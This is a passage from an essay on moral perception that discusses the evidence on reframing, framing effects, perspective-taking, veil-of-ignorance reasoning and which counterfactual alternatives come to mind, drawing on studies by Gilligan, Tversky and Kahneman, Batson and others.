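Inventing an option, even honestly, is a different achievement from seeing a situation correctly. Another manager might understand exactly what Christmas means to both families and never think of dividing the day. A third might think of it at once but overlook that there are no buses on Christmas Day and Priya has no car. Biss and Ratajczyk both have good reason to distinguish the two achievements.

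But either one can lead to the other. Murdoch thought that good action tends to follow from seeing well, and it may usually happen that way. Ruth, though, noticed the hour of Owen's dinner and the residents at their lunch only after she thought of splitting the shift. This is moral perception only in the broad sense. Her first two lists were accurate, but neither included the residents, so she couldn't have found them by studying the lists longer.

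## Whether reframing reveals something or only shifts opinion

When Tim went from thinking "I was lucky" to thinking "the driver passed her over", he believed he had noticed something. But a new description can also change people's opinions without showing them anything, which is why butchers would rather label mince "75% lean" than "25% fat". Psychological research on moral development suggests that people can often find a second, sensible way of looking at a problem when asked, while experiments on wording suggest that changing a few words can lead people to give the opposite answer.

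### Jake, Amy and the drawing of two women

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg studied children's moral reasoning with a story about a man, Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A local druggist has a drug that might save her, but he charges ten times what it costs him to make. Heinz can raise only half the price, and the druggist won't lower it or wait for the rest. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should steal the drug.

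Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, compared the answers of two eleven-year-olds in her book *In a Different Voice* (1982). Jake says Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. He adds that the druggist can earn the money again, but Heinz can't get his wife back. Amy says Heinz shouldn't steal, but his wife shouldn't die either. She points out that if Heinz went to prison, his wife might fall ill again with nobody to get her more of the drug. She thinks Heinz should talk it over with the druggist or borrow the money.

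Amy's answer is less mature by Kohlberg's standards, but Gilligan thought Amy was answering a different question. Jake took Kohlberg to be asking whether Heinz should steal, and Amy took him to be asking what Heinz should do about his wife's need. Gilligan called Jake's outlook one of justice and Amy's one of care. She found boys more inclined to justice and girls to care, though later research has found the difference to be small.

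Gilligan, in *Moral orientation and moral development*, compares the justice and care outlooks to a drawing that, like the duck-rabbit, can be seen in two ways, as a young woman or an old one. Viewers at first see only one of the women, and may still find her more compelling after seeing both. Gilligan suspects that this preference encourages people to think there is a single right way of seeing.

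In the drawing, the same line forms the young woman's jaw and the old woman's nose. Jake and Amy similarly see the druggist's refusal in two different ways. Jake sees a conflict between a man's property and a woman's life, while Amy sees a breakdown between two people who might still reach an understanding. The comparison is slightly too generous to Amy, because Heinz has already tried to borrow and the druggist has already said no, so her solutions fit the story less well than the old woman fits the drawing. Amy noticed a problem with stealing that Jake overlooked, but she also missed some facts that he took into account.

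The philosopher Peggy DesAutels developed the comparison in *Gestalt Shifts in Moral Perception* (1996), where she argues that a moral situation is even less likely than a drawing to have one final description. She says people "reperceive" situations all the time, sometimes by noticing a detail they had missed, as John might have done on the train, and sometimes by changing their whole outlook.

George Orwell described a more dramatic change during the Spanish Civil War, when he saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot. He admitted that he was a poor shot and was thinking mainly about getting back to his own trench, but said the trousers were also part of the reason, because a man in that state "is visibly a fellow creature". Maibom and Furlane, in *Getting our Shift Together*, think the soldier's vulnerability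 aroused Orwell's empathy, which reorganised what he saw. They apply DesAutels's idea of a framework shift, in which someone switches between two ways of organising an entire experience that he can't combine. On their reading, Orwell could see the man as a fascist or a fellow creature, but not as both at once.

The philosopher Owen Flanagan and his co-author Kathryn Jackson had objected to this part of Gilligan's comparison. Nobody can see the vase and the faces at once in the well-known drawing, but people can think about rights and needs together. Someone might agree with Jake that a life matters more than property and still want Heinz to try talking once more. Their objection seems right for most moral problems. Orwell presumably still knew that he was looking at an enemy soldier, even if he no longer felt like shooting him.

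### Another way to think about a porcupine

D. Kay Johnston, who worked with Gilligan, tested how easily people switch from one outlook to the other. She gave sixty adolescents, aged eleven or fifteen, problems from Aesop's fables. In one, a family of moles lets a porcupine share their burrow for the winter. His quills keep pricking them, so they ask him to leave, and he refuses.

Johnston asked each adolescent what the problem was and how to solve it. Some took a justice approach and applied a rule, for example that the burrow belongs to the moles and the porcupine has to go. Others took a care approach and looked for a way to meet everybody's needs, such as digging a bigger burrow or covering the porcupine with a blanket. Then she asked, "Is there another way to think about this problem?" According to Gilligan's account, about half switched approaches, with slightly more fifteen-year-olds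 doing so than eleven-year-olds. Others switched after the interviewer hinted at the other approach. Most could then say which solution they thought best and explain why.

Adolescents in Johnston's study who began by talking about ownership were often already able to think about the animals' needs. This is encouraging, because one short question was enough to bring out the second approach. But the question also implied that the interviewer would like a different answer, and an obliging fifteen-year-old will usually try to supply one. Johnston sorted the answers into Gilligan's two categories, which made it harder to discover a third. Her results also can't show that the second answer was any better. Giving the porcupine a blanket is a good idea, but switching from that to throwing him out in the snow would also count as a change of outlook.

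### Two hundred saved, four hundred dead

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known experiment on framing in 1981. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between these programmes:

- Under programme A, 200 people will be saved.
- Under programme B, there is a 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved and a 2/3 chance that nobody will be.

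Another group read the same introduction but had different choices:

- Under programme C, 400 people will die.
- Under programme D, there is a 1/3 chance that nobody will die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 will.

Programme A, which saves 200 of 600 people, is the same as programme C, in which 400 die. Programmes B and D are the same gamble. Yet 72% of the first group favoured A, and only 22% of the second group favoured C.

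The two wordings pushed people towards opposite choices, and the same facts can't favour both. This is a problem for the view that each wording revealed something, even though "400 people will die" draws attention to deaths that someone who has just read about 200 survivors may not have thought about.

That conclusion assumes the wordings state the same facts. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, warns that when they don't, nobody can infer anything about framing or human rationality. In earlier experiments, he found that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200. People who read it that way have a good reason to prefer A to C. Other psychologists have found framing effects even after making the numbers exact, so this is probably only part of the explanation.

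In the disease problem, people also choose the programme they favour, which is different from judging what is right. Researchers have therefore tried explicitly moral questions. In one that Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron published in 1996, Nick is selling a 1984 Mazda with 40,000 miles on it. He knows that a third of that year's cars break down at 50,000. Kathy asks him which year had the defect, Nick falsely says 1983, and she buys the car. People read three versions, in which Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Of those who read about the stranger first, 88% rated the lie as worse when he told it to a friend, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first.

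Changing the order of the stories is framing in a broader sense than changing the wording, but it raises the same worry, because the order can't affect how bad the lie is. Training in ethics doesn't remove the effect. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers with doctorates in ethics a pair of cases, one about harming by acting and one about harming by failing to act. In one order, 38% judged the two equally good or bad, and in the other, 17% did. In a study of trolley problems, however, the order made no significant difference to whether people thought it acceptable to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others.

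*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive wording, such as lives saved, with a negative one, such as lives lost. When different people read each wording, the average effect was half a standard deviation (d = 0.50), so a typical person who read one wording would rank higher than about 69% of the people who read the other.

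This estimate is probably too high, because the published studies included suspiciously few small ones with weak effects, and many results were only just statistically significant. After estimating what was missing, the researchers lowered the effect to 0.22, which would put the typical person in one group above about 59% of the other.

Even the smaller figure is less relevant to Tim than it seems, because more than four-fifths of the results came from the disease problem or variations on it. Scenarios with no lives at stake had a similar average effect (0.43 before the correction), but there were only 25 such results. So there is good evidence that wording affects judgements about saving some people and losing others, but it is much less certain how much it affects an ordinary judgement about a cab, a shift or a daughter-in-law.

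### How many judgements would have changed

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on the meta-analysis, uses framing effects to challenge moral intuitions, which he defines as moral beliefs that people hold without inferring them from other beliefs. He argues that if an unreliable process produces a belief, and we ought to know this, we need independent support for the belief. A process is unreliable if it gives different answers to the same question when the wording changes. He argues that moral intuitions are formed this way in many circumstances, and that we ought to know it by now. In those circumstances, he concludes, an intuition isn't justified until we can infer it from something else.

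If this applies to Jim's certainty about the burning cat, Audi is wrong to count it as knowledge that needs no inference.

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that showing that framing has some effect isn't enough to show that moral intuitions are unreliable. People sometimes see things wrongly too, and we don't conclude that eyesight is unreliable. We need to know how likely a person is to have judged differently under the other frame. In the Mazda study, 88% of people gave a particular answer in one order and 66% gave it in the other. Demaree-Cotton takes this 22-point difference to mean a 22% chance that any one person's answer depended on the order. She did the same for the other studies she could find, leaving out those that asked only for a choice or a preference. Where there was a framing effect, about 80% of judgements on average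 would have stayed the same under the other frame.

Sinnott-Armstrong suggested that a belief isn't justified if it has a 45% chance of being wrong. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% reliability may well be good enough, at least until someone finds a particular reason for doubt. She also expects framing to matter less outside the laboratory. Most of the studies use strange dilemmas that people have no firm opinion about, and research on other subjects suggests that strongly held attitudes are harder to shift. Few people would become more accepting of torturing a child because the question was reworded. But she admits that nobody had tested this properly for everyday moral judgements.

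McDonald and her colleagues rightly object to the subtraction. It is accurate only if the frame moves everyone it affects in the same direction. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so Demaree-Cotton's 22% is the minimum share of people affected. Suppose 34% of people would call the lie to a friend worse only if they read about the stranger first, 12% would do so only if they read about the friend first, and the other 54% would do so either way. The results would still be 88% and 66%, but the order would affect the answers of 46% of people.

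Reframing sometimes moves people's judgments in opposite directions. Demaree-Cotton's table includes a study about a man who can save a group of prisoners by shooting one of them. When the story was about "Jim" instead of "you", the share of non-philosophers who thought the shooting obligatory rose from 19% to 53%, while the share of philosophers who thought so fell from 36% to 9%. An audience with equal numbers of each would have shown a difference of less than four points, although nearly a third of its members would have changed their minds. Demaree-Cotton doubts that "you" and "Jim" are morally equivalent, since you know more about your own motives than about his. That may be a reason to drop the study from her average, but the difference between two overall percentages can still understate how many people changed their minds.

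However, if the question has a right answer, a person who would change her answer is wrong under only one of the two frames. So even if 46% of people would change their answers, and both orders of the stories were equally common, the order would make about 23% of the answers wrong, well short of 45%.

Researchers have to give the same people both versions to find out whose judgements change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this with four types of framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. Sinnott-Armstrong and his colleagues also argue that how much unreliability people should tolerate depends on the stakes. A one-in-five chance of error would be alarming in a jury, though it hardly matters when people are judging Nick.

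Demaree-Cotton's reply refutes the claim that framing effects alone make moral intuitions worthless. But it can't show that the judgements that stay the same under different framings are true, since a whole town can share a mistake that reframing doesn't change.

Most of these experiments also measure whether people judge an act right or wrong, which is different from what they notice. Everybody who answered the disease problem presumably thought that deaths mattered, but they disagreed about which programme to choose. In *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, Andow (2018) tested whether judgements about which features matter are more stable than verdicts. He concluded that anyone who thinks these judgements of relevance are seriously unstable still has to show it. So Tim could still be more reliable about whether the woman mattered than about what he owed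 her.

### Agamemnon's two descriptions

In the usual framing experiments, each person sees only one description or doesn't realise that the two descriptions are equivalent. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez points out that people tend to stop judging the two differently once someone shows them that the descriptions are equivalent. He thinks it can still be rational to value something differently under two descriptions while knowing that they describe the same thing.

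His example is Agamemnon, in the play by Aeschylus. The Greek fleet is waiting at Aulis for a wind to take it to Troy, and a prophet says that the goddess Artemis wants Agamemnon to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and his people, but he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

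Economists usually think it irrational to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because whichever you choose, you would rather have another. Agamemnon seems to be in this position. Bermúdez calls his preferences only "quasi-cyclical", because he thinks people prefer outcomes *as they describe them*. Each description brings out different reasons. Agamemnon can only do justice to a terrible situation by responding to all these reasons, so it is rational for him to be torn.

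Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, objects that Agamemnon knows both descriptions refer to the same death. He can think about that death as such, so Bermúdez isn't entitled to say that Agamemnon's preferences concern only the described versions. Zultan (2022) argues that Bermúdez has confused preferring an outcome with preferring an aspect of it. On this view, Agamemnon likes that the sacrifice obeys the goddess and hates that it kills his child. He has to trade these off, like someone who likes a flat's location but hates its rent, and his preferences need not be cyclical.

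Except for puzzles about I-frames and we-frames, Zultan's account seems simpler, and it keeps the most useful part of the example. Agamemnon needs both descriptions to understand what he is about to do, whether or not his preferences are consistent. In the play, once he has decided, he has his men gag Iphigenia and lift her over the altar like a goat. By then he seems to have stopped thinking of her as his daughter. Zultan also allows that framing can sometimes change how a person perceives one aspect of an outcome, and reframing could affect moral perception in this way.

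Bermúdez thinks people could use the same ability in political arguments, for instance when one side talks about gun control and the other about gun safety. They would step back from their own description, imagine the issue as the other side describes it, and keep both in mind while comparing the reasons each brings out. Psychologists have studied related skills in therapy patients and in children, but Bermúdez acknowledges that nobody has directly studied these particular skills.

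### Four tests of a new description

Johnston's adolescents show that a second description is often available, and the disease problem shows that it may deserve no more trust than the first. A person who has just redescribed a situation therefore needs some way to check the result. The evidence suggests four tests:

- **It points to a fact that someone can check.** Amy says that Heinz might go to prison while his wife still needs the drug. That is a fact about what theft risks, and it would matter to Jake too.
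- **It survives a return to the first description.** People back down in the disease problem because they no longer see any difference once both wordings are in front of them. If Tim puts his good luck back into the story, the woman is still standing on the pavement.
- **It explains why the first look missed the feature.** Tim was relieved to get a cab. Jake thought he had to choose between a life and some money, so he didn't ask what would happen to the couple next week. Without an explanation like these, the change may only be one of mood.
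- **It does more than suit the observer.** Murdoch's M had reason to distrust a picture of D that flattered her jealousy, and the same goes for any description that happens to let its author off.

Orwell's new view of the soldier revealed a fact about him that the word "Fascist" had hidden. Anyone else looking over the parapet would have seen him holding up his trousers. He was still an enemy, probably carrying a message, but that doesn't make him any less a fellow creature. Orwell also explains why he might have overlooked this. He had come to Spain to shoot at "Fascists", so that was what he expected to see. Not shooting did suit him in one way, because he wanted to get back to his trench and would probably have missed. But he says so himself, and letting the man go could have harmed his own side.

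Suppose that after selling Kathy the Mazda, Nick tells himself, "I sold her a car that will most likely be fine." This is true, since only a third of those cars break down, and Kathy could look that up. But the description leaves out that she asked him about the defect and that he lied, which got him $4,700 and left her with the risk. Once he includes her question, the odds no longer excuse him, because she was trying to find them out for herself. He also can't say that he had overlooked the odds before, because he knew them when he lied.

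A fact isn't enough by itself, because a true statement can distort a situation by drawing attention away from something else, as Nick's excuse does. The other tests have exceptions too. A woman who has blamed herself for years for her husband's rages may one day describe them as bullying. That description favours her, and it may also be right. When a description favours the observer, there is reason to check it more carefully, which she could do by asking her sister what she has seen.

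None of the tests can show whether Orwell should have shot the soldier. The soldier was a fellow creature, and his message might have got Orwell's friends killed. Both descriptions pass the tests, as "following Artemis's will" and "murdering his daughter" might for someone who shared Agamemnon's religion. The tests can help Orwell keep both descriptions in mind, but he still has to decide how much each matters.

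Checks on whether a reframing reveals something depend on what people already count as relevant. A clock can prove that a Black customer in a segregated town waited twenty minutes while the shopkeeper served white customers who came in after him. The shopkeeper may accept this and still see no insult. He could begin by asking the customer what it was like to wait.

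## Whether imagining another person's viewpoint improves moral perception

If the shopkeeper doesn't want to ask the customer what it was like to wait, he can try to imagine it. Many people would advise him to, because they think imagining a situation from someone else's position helps a person understand it and act better.

Adam Smith based a moral theory on imagining other people's situations in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He argued that we cannot sense what a man on the rack is suffering, and can form an idea of it only by imagining ourselves in his place. But people don't do this equally for everyone. Smith remarked that a man who expected to lose his little finger the next day would lie awake all night, but could sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. Smith therefore added an impartial spectator, an imagined onlooker with no stake in the matter.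 When people consider how this onlooker would see them, they realise that they count for no more than anyone else.

Hannah Arendt took a similar idea from Kant, who recommended thinking from the standpoint of others. In her essay "Truth and Politics" (1967), she called this representative thinking. Someone forming an opinion on a public question imagines how it looks from the positions of people who are absent. She asks what she would think in their place, without adopting their feelings or counting how many would agree with her. In lectures from the same period, Arendt gave the example of a slum building. An onlooker who imagines how she would feel if she had to live there can perceive poverty and misery that the building doesn't directly show. Arendt added that the tenants might judge the building less harshly, because hopelessness may have dulled their outrage.

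Arendt's onlooker could therefore judge the building correctly but still be wrong about what the tenants feel. Imagining their viewpoint might make her more accurate about their thoughts and feelings, more concerned for them, or aware for the first time that the state of the building affects anyone. Only the last is moral perception in the broad sense, and the evidence for each is different.

### Imagining yourself there, or imagining her

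Smith realised that "changing places" is ambiguous. A man consoling a friend whose only son has died could imagine losing a son of his own, but Smith thought that sympathy requires him to imagine being his friend, with his friend's character and circumstances.

In *Perspective-Taking*, the psychologist C. Daniel Batson (1997) tested whether imagining another person's feelings has a different effect from imagining oneself in that person's situation. Undergraduates listened to a fake radio interview with a young woman in serious need. Some were told to imagine how she felt, some to imagine how they would feel in her situation, and some to stay objective and detached. Both kinds of imagining produced empathy, by which Batson means feelings such as sympathy and compassion, but imagining themselves in her situation also upset the students. McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020), in *Is Empathy the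 Default Response to Suffering?*, point out that people can relieve such distress by avoiding the sufferer instead of helping.

In *As you would have them do unto you* (2003), Batson, Lishner and colleagues tested whether imagining oneself in another's place leads to fairer behaviour. Participants assigned one task to themselves and another to a stranger, and one task was clearly more desirable. Imagining themselves in the stranger's place did little to make their decisions fairer. In a second experiment, participants began with an advantage over the other person and could give it up, and the same exercise made many more of them do so. When two people start out equal, imagining the other's place may only remind you that you would both like the better task. If you start ahead, it also makes you consider what it is like to be behind.

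### Guessing what a partner thinks

People expect perspective-taking to make them more accurate. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley described some of their planned tests to 336 people and asked which group would do better, people told to put themselves in the other person's shoes or people given no special instructions. About 68% chose the perspective-takers.

The researchers then ran 25 experiments. In the first 15, participants judged strangers: they identified emotions from faces or postures, looked at photographs of eyes and chose words for what the people were thinking, told real smiles from fake ones, or decided who was lying. In later experiments, they predicted how a partner or a new acquaintance would rate activities, films, jokes, works of art or opinions. Across all 25, telling participants to take the other person's perspective made them slightly less accurate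 (d = -0.23). A typical person given this instruction would score higher than only about 41% of those not given it.

The last experiment compared imagining a partner's viewpoint with asking the partner directly. The researchers recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted, on a seven-point scale, how much the other would agree with 20 statements, such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits". Some predictors first spent about five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent that time asking their partner about half or all of the statements.

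| What the predictor did first | Average error, in scale points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking helped only with the statements the couple had discussed, which is unsurprising because the people who asked had heard the answers. Yet they barely seemed to realise that they had done better. Confidence ratings did not differ reliably between the groups, and people in every group greatly overestimated how many statements they had got right.

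Perspective-taking did reduce one kind of error. In one story, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside, and her sister moves it to a red one without her knowing. Participants told to take Vicki's perspective were less likely to think she would look in the red container. But thinking less about your own view helps only if you replace it with something better. Married people tend to agree with each other, and those in an earlier study would have predicted their partner's preferences better by assuming that they agreed about everything.

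These experiments tested the effect of telling people to take someone's perspective, and people who weren't told to may have done so anyway. Eyal and colleagues also concede that they may have missed a situation in which it helps. Still, the 25 experiments found no consistent benefit, so the shopkeeper should not expect to learn what his customer felt by imagining it harder. But if he asks, the customer may say that he didn't mind waiting, since any other answer could be dangerous in a segregated town.

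### Practising on novels

A novel can tell readers directly what its characters think, so fiction might give them practice and correction that they don't get from imagining a stranger's viewpoint. Nussbaum admires Henry James partly because she hopes novels refine moral attention. In *Imaginative Simulation in the Moral Life*, Matthew Kuan Johnson argues that projecting oneself into a character's experience makes some forms of moral perception possible, because it uses many of the same mental processes as real experience.

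In 2013, David Comer Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported in *Science* that reading a short piece of literary fiction improved people's scores on tests of understanding others, including the one with photographs of eyes. People who read popular fiction, nonfiction or nothing did worse. But when Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues repeated the comparison with nearly 800 people in 2016, they found no advantage for literary fiction. A large project that re-ran social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* also failed to reproduce the result in 2018.

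David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir pooled fourteen studies in the same year and found a small average benefit from reading fiction (g = 0.15), which would place a typical fiction reader above about 56% of the comparison group. A larger meta-analysis by Lena Wimmer and colleagues in 2024 found a similar average of 0.14.

A few pages is not much reading, and people who have read a lot of fiction do tend to score better. They may have learned from the novels, or they may enjoy novels because they already understand people well. Either way, their scores don't settle whether fiction improves moral perception, because a reader can become quicker at naming the expression in someone's eyes and still fail to notice that the person needs help.

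### Sheri Summers and the waiting list

Batson was mainly interested in concern rather than accuracy. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), he hypothesizes that empathic concern makes people want to improve another person's welfare for that person's sake, and he believes experiments strongly support this. But most of these experiments compared people told to imagine a sufferer's feelings with people told to stay detached, so they can't show whether imagining raised concern or detachment lowered it.

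McAuliffe and colleagues collected 177 results from 85 papers, looking for studies that compared people told to imagine another person's feelings or to stay objective with people given no such instructions. Those who imagined the other's feelings reported much more empathic concern than those who stayed objective (g = 0.68), but hardly more than those given no instructions (g = 0.08, which could easily be chance). Staying objective lowered concern by almost half a standard deviation compared with no instructions. It seems that people usually feel concern when they hear about someone's suffering, and that telling them to imagine the person's feelings adds little. In one preregistered experiment from 2018, people given no instructions rated their empathy at 5.67 out of 7.

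The concern people feel when they imagine someone else's viewpoint can be unfair to others. *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson, 1995) describes an experiment about Sheri Summers, a seriously ill girl waiting for treatment to make her life more comfortable. Participants listened to an interview with her and could then move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children who were needier or had waited longer. Of the participants who had tried to imagine her feelings, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of those who had tried to stay objective.

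The children who lost their places presumably had feelings too, but nobody had interviewed them. Given the meta-analysis, the 33% may be the more unusual figure, because people given no instructions might have behaved much like those who imagined how Sheri felt.

In Batson's companion experiment, participants who favoured someone they felt empathy for still tended to agree that doing so was less fair. Empathy seems to have changed what they wanted to do more than what they recognised as fair.

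Concern for one person can also extend to others in the same group. In *Empathy and Attitudes* (1997), Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues found that people who felt empathy for a young woman with AIDS became more positive about people with AIDS in general, and that empathy for a homeless man similarly improved attitudes toward homeless people. Thinking better of homeless people doesn't make anyone else wait longer for help, but moving Sheri up the waiting list would, so in her case it matters whether a person imagines the other children as well.

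### Choosing without knowing who you are

John Rawls proposed a way to take everyone's position into account at once. As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains, he imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what their own status, race, gender, wealth or abilities would be, so they couldn't choose principles that favour themselves.

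In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) applied this kind of reasoning to particular decisions in seven experiments with over 6,000 participants. One used the footbridge problem, where pushing one man to his death saves five others. Participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people, which would give them a 5/6 chance of surviving if the man is pushed and a 1/6 chance if he is not. They then judged the ordinary version of the problem, and were more willing to approve of the push than people who had not done the exercise.

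The exercise had similar effects on a medical dilemma, a policy for driverless cars and a real donation, where it led people to favour the more effective of two charities. Huang and colleagues found that ordinary perspective-taking could not explain the results. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues later tested the exercise on who should get a ventilator during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias* reports that older people opposed giving priority to younger patients, but favoured it after considering what they would want if they didn't know their own age.

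That is good evidence that an imagined viewpoint can reduce self-serving bias. In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman go further and argue that the results support consequentialist approaches to ethics, which judge acts by their outcomes. This doesn't follow so easily, because giving people an equal chance of being anyone makes the number of people helped decisive from the start. Rawls rejected that way of setting up the choice. He thought people behind his veil would want to protect whoever ended up worst off. The man on the footbridge could also object that the odds leave out a relevant fact, that someone is about to use his body to stop a trolley.

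Behind the veil of ignorance, Tim would have an equal chance of being himself, the woman or her daughter. He would probably want the cab to go to the woman and her daughter, since he would have a two in three chance of being one of the people it had passed. But he can make this calculation only if he has already counted all three people. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, connect veil-of-ignorance reasoning with how accessible other people's perspectives are. The woman's perspective was not accessible to Tim while he was thinking only about his ride.

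### Sharing a bad point of view

Sheri has done nothing wrong, but people also try to understand those who have done wrong or are tempted to. The philosopher Olivia Bailey raises a puzzle about such attempts in *Empathy with vicious perspectives?* (2021). She uses "empathy" to mean taking another person's perspective and coming to share their emotion.

In one of her cases, a man is tempted not to report a manufacturing problem because he fears losing his job. To empathise with him fully, a friend would have to feel how attractive it is to keep quiet. But if McDowell is right that virtue silences such considerations, a fully virtuous friend can't feel this, even if she can predict what he will do. That looks like a failing, because virtuous people are supposed to meet others' needs, and he may need somebody to understand him. It won't comfort him much that she understands wanting to keep a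 job in general, but not wanting to keep it by staying quiet about the problem.

Bailey considers whether a virtuous person might have several ways of responding emotionally, acting from one and entering the others in imagination. She worries that this would make the person strangely fragmented. Those who think McDowell's standard is too demanding can more easily explain how a good person imagines temptation, since a decent woman who has been tempted can remember what it was like.

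Taking the man's viewpoint may help her notice how frightened he is, which matters for how she should talk to him. But silence would still be just as bad for the people who will use the product. She might also start to think the fault is as minor as he would like it to be. Johnson likewise holds that imagining can train vicious patterns of perception as well as virtuous ones.

### People whose viewpoint nobody imagines

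*The Hidden Problem in Moral Imagination* (2022), an essay on a Cardiff University blog, questions whether people need more imagination. It argues that their imaginations are usually already filled with images, metaphors and stories absorbed from their society. The essay calls this shared stock the social imagination.

Its main example comes from the writer and philosopher Chloé Cooper Jones, who was born with a rare condition that left her much shorter than most women, with a curved spine. When her teenage friends discussed who was attractive, she writes, her disability kept her "off that scale altogether, like an animal or a child." If one of these friends had tried to imagine Jones's viewpoint, she might have pictured a brave girl with more serious things than boys on her mind, and felt very sympathetic. That would only have strengthened her mistake of leaving Jones off the scale.

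Eyal and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from experiments in which perspective-taking made people rely less on stereotypes, for instance about the elderly. But they warn that a person can drop a stereotype without replacing it with anything more accurate. This supports the Cardiff essay's view that what people imagine often needs correcting rather than enlarging. Jones's own account of her adolescence can correct some of what readers imagine, because it includes things they probably would not have made up.

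Jones's friends seem not to have considered that she had any feelings about romance. Batson's account of concern doesn't help explain this, because he thinks people feel empathic concern when they already perceive someone as being in need and value that person's welfare. Urbanska (2019) comes closer to moral perception, with evidence that more empathic people see an inequality as more unfair because they feel angry on the victim's behalf. But the participants were judging an inequality that the researchers had presented to them.

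Participants in the other experiments also knew whose viewpoints to consider. Batson's students knew they were supposed to think about the woman on the radio, Eyal's couples knew whose opinions to predict, and Huang's participants knew who was on the bridge and who was on the track. There is good evidence that an impartial viewpoint reduces self-serving bias, little evidence that trying to imagine someone adds to the concern people feel anyway, and fairly strong evidence that it doesn't make them more accurate. These studies don't test whether imagining another viewpoint helps people notice someone they had overlooked. To test that, an experiment would have to describe a situation without saying whose viewpoint mattered, and then see whom people thought of. One of Jones's friends could have learned a lot by asking her which boy she liked, but only if it had occurred to the friend that Jones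 might like one.

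## Which alternatives come to mind, and how they shape judgement

It apparently never occurred to Chloé Cooper Jones's friends to wonder which boy she liked. Most of the ways an event could have gone differently never cross anyone's mind. Psychologists have found that when people do imagine alternatives, they tend to think of what usually happens and what ought to happen. This is a problem for anyone who hopes imagination will show people what habit and upbringing have led them to overlook.

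### Undoing what is unusual

Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, proposed that people judge how normal an event is by comparing it with the alternatives it brings to mind. People remember some of these alternatives from similar occasions and imagine others on the spot. An event seems abnormal when a different outcome is easy to imagine, and normal when it mostly reminds people of similar events, even if nobody expected it.

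Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested which alternatives people imagine. Participants read about a man who died on his way home when a teenager on drugs ran a red light and hit his car. They completed the family's thought, "If only ...". In one version, the man had left work at his usual time but taken the scenic road along the shore instead of his usual route. In the other, he had taken his usual route but left early. Of the answers that mentioned the time or the route, more than 80% replaced the unusual choice with the usual one. Taking the scenic road would also have saved the man who left early, but few people thought of it.

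Misfortunes also seem worse when a better outcome is easy to imagine. Most people expect a driver robbed by a hitch-hiker to regret the lift more if he almost never picks anyone up. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) reports two preregistered studies, with a total of 684 participants, that reproduced this kind of difference. Kahneman and Miller also describe an experiment on compensation for a man badly injured in a robbery. Participants awarded him over $100,000 more if the robbery happened in a shop he had gone to only because his regular one was closed. His injuries were the same in both versions, so the change of shop should have made no difference to what he deserved.

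People also tend to imagine different actions for whoever they are focusing on, and to treat everything else as background. In one story, Helen pulls out to overtake a truck and sees a car coming at her. When researchers asked how the two cars avoided a crash, most participants credited Helen, although the other driver could have braked. Kahneman and Miller suspect that this helps explain why people blame victims of violence. Reports of an assault often present the attacker's behaviour as a given and describe what the victim did, so readers think of what the victim could have done differently.

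### Immoral options that seem impossible

Moral expectations also affect what people imagine. In *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) asked paid online participants whether someone could possibly solve a problem in various ways. Some had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and others had to wait 1.5 seconds first. According to TheScienceBreaker's *By default people treat immoral actions as impossible*, both groups considered ordinary solutions, such as taking a taxi, possible. But hurried participants called immoral and irrational solutions impossible almost 40% of the time, while those who had to wait rarely did.

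Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that ignoring immoral and irrational options makes practical sense, because people shouldn't choose them and can save time by not considering them. Phillips and Cushman found that people's judgements about whether someone was forced to do something matched participants' hurried answers about what was possible better than their reflective ones. So the hurried answers seem to reflect the possibilities people rely on when making other judgements, and not just a loose use of "impossible" to mean "out of the question".

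Watkins and Brandt (2019) reproduced the effect in *The moral landscape of war* and found that it varied with how immoral the action was, for instance between killing a person and torturing a child. The results did not support their prediction that the rules of war, which allow soldiers to kill enemy combatants, would change what seemed possible.

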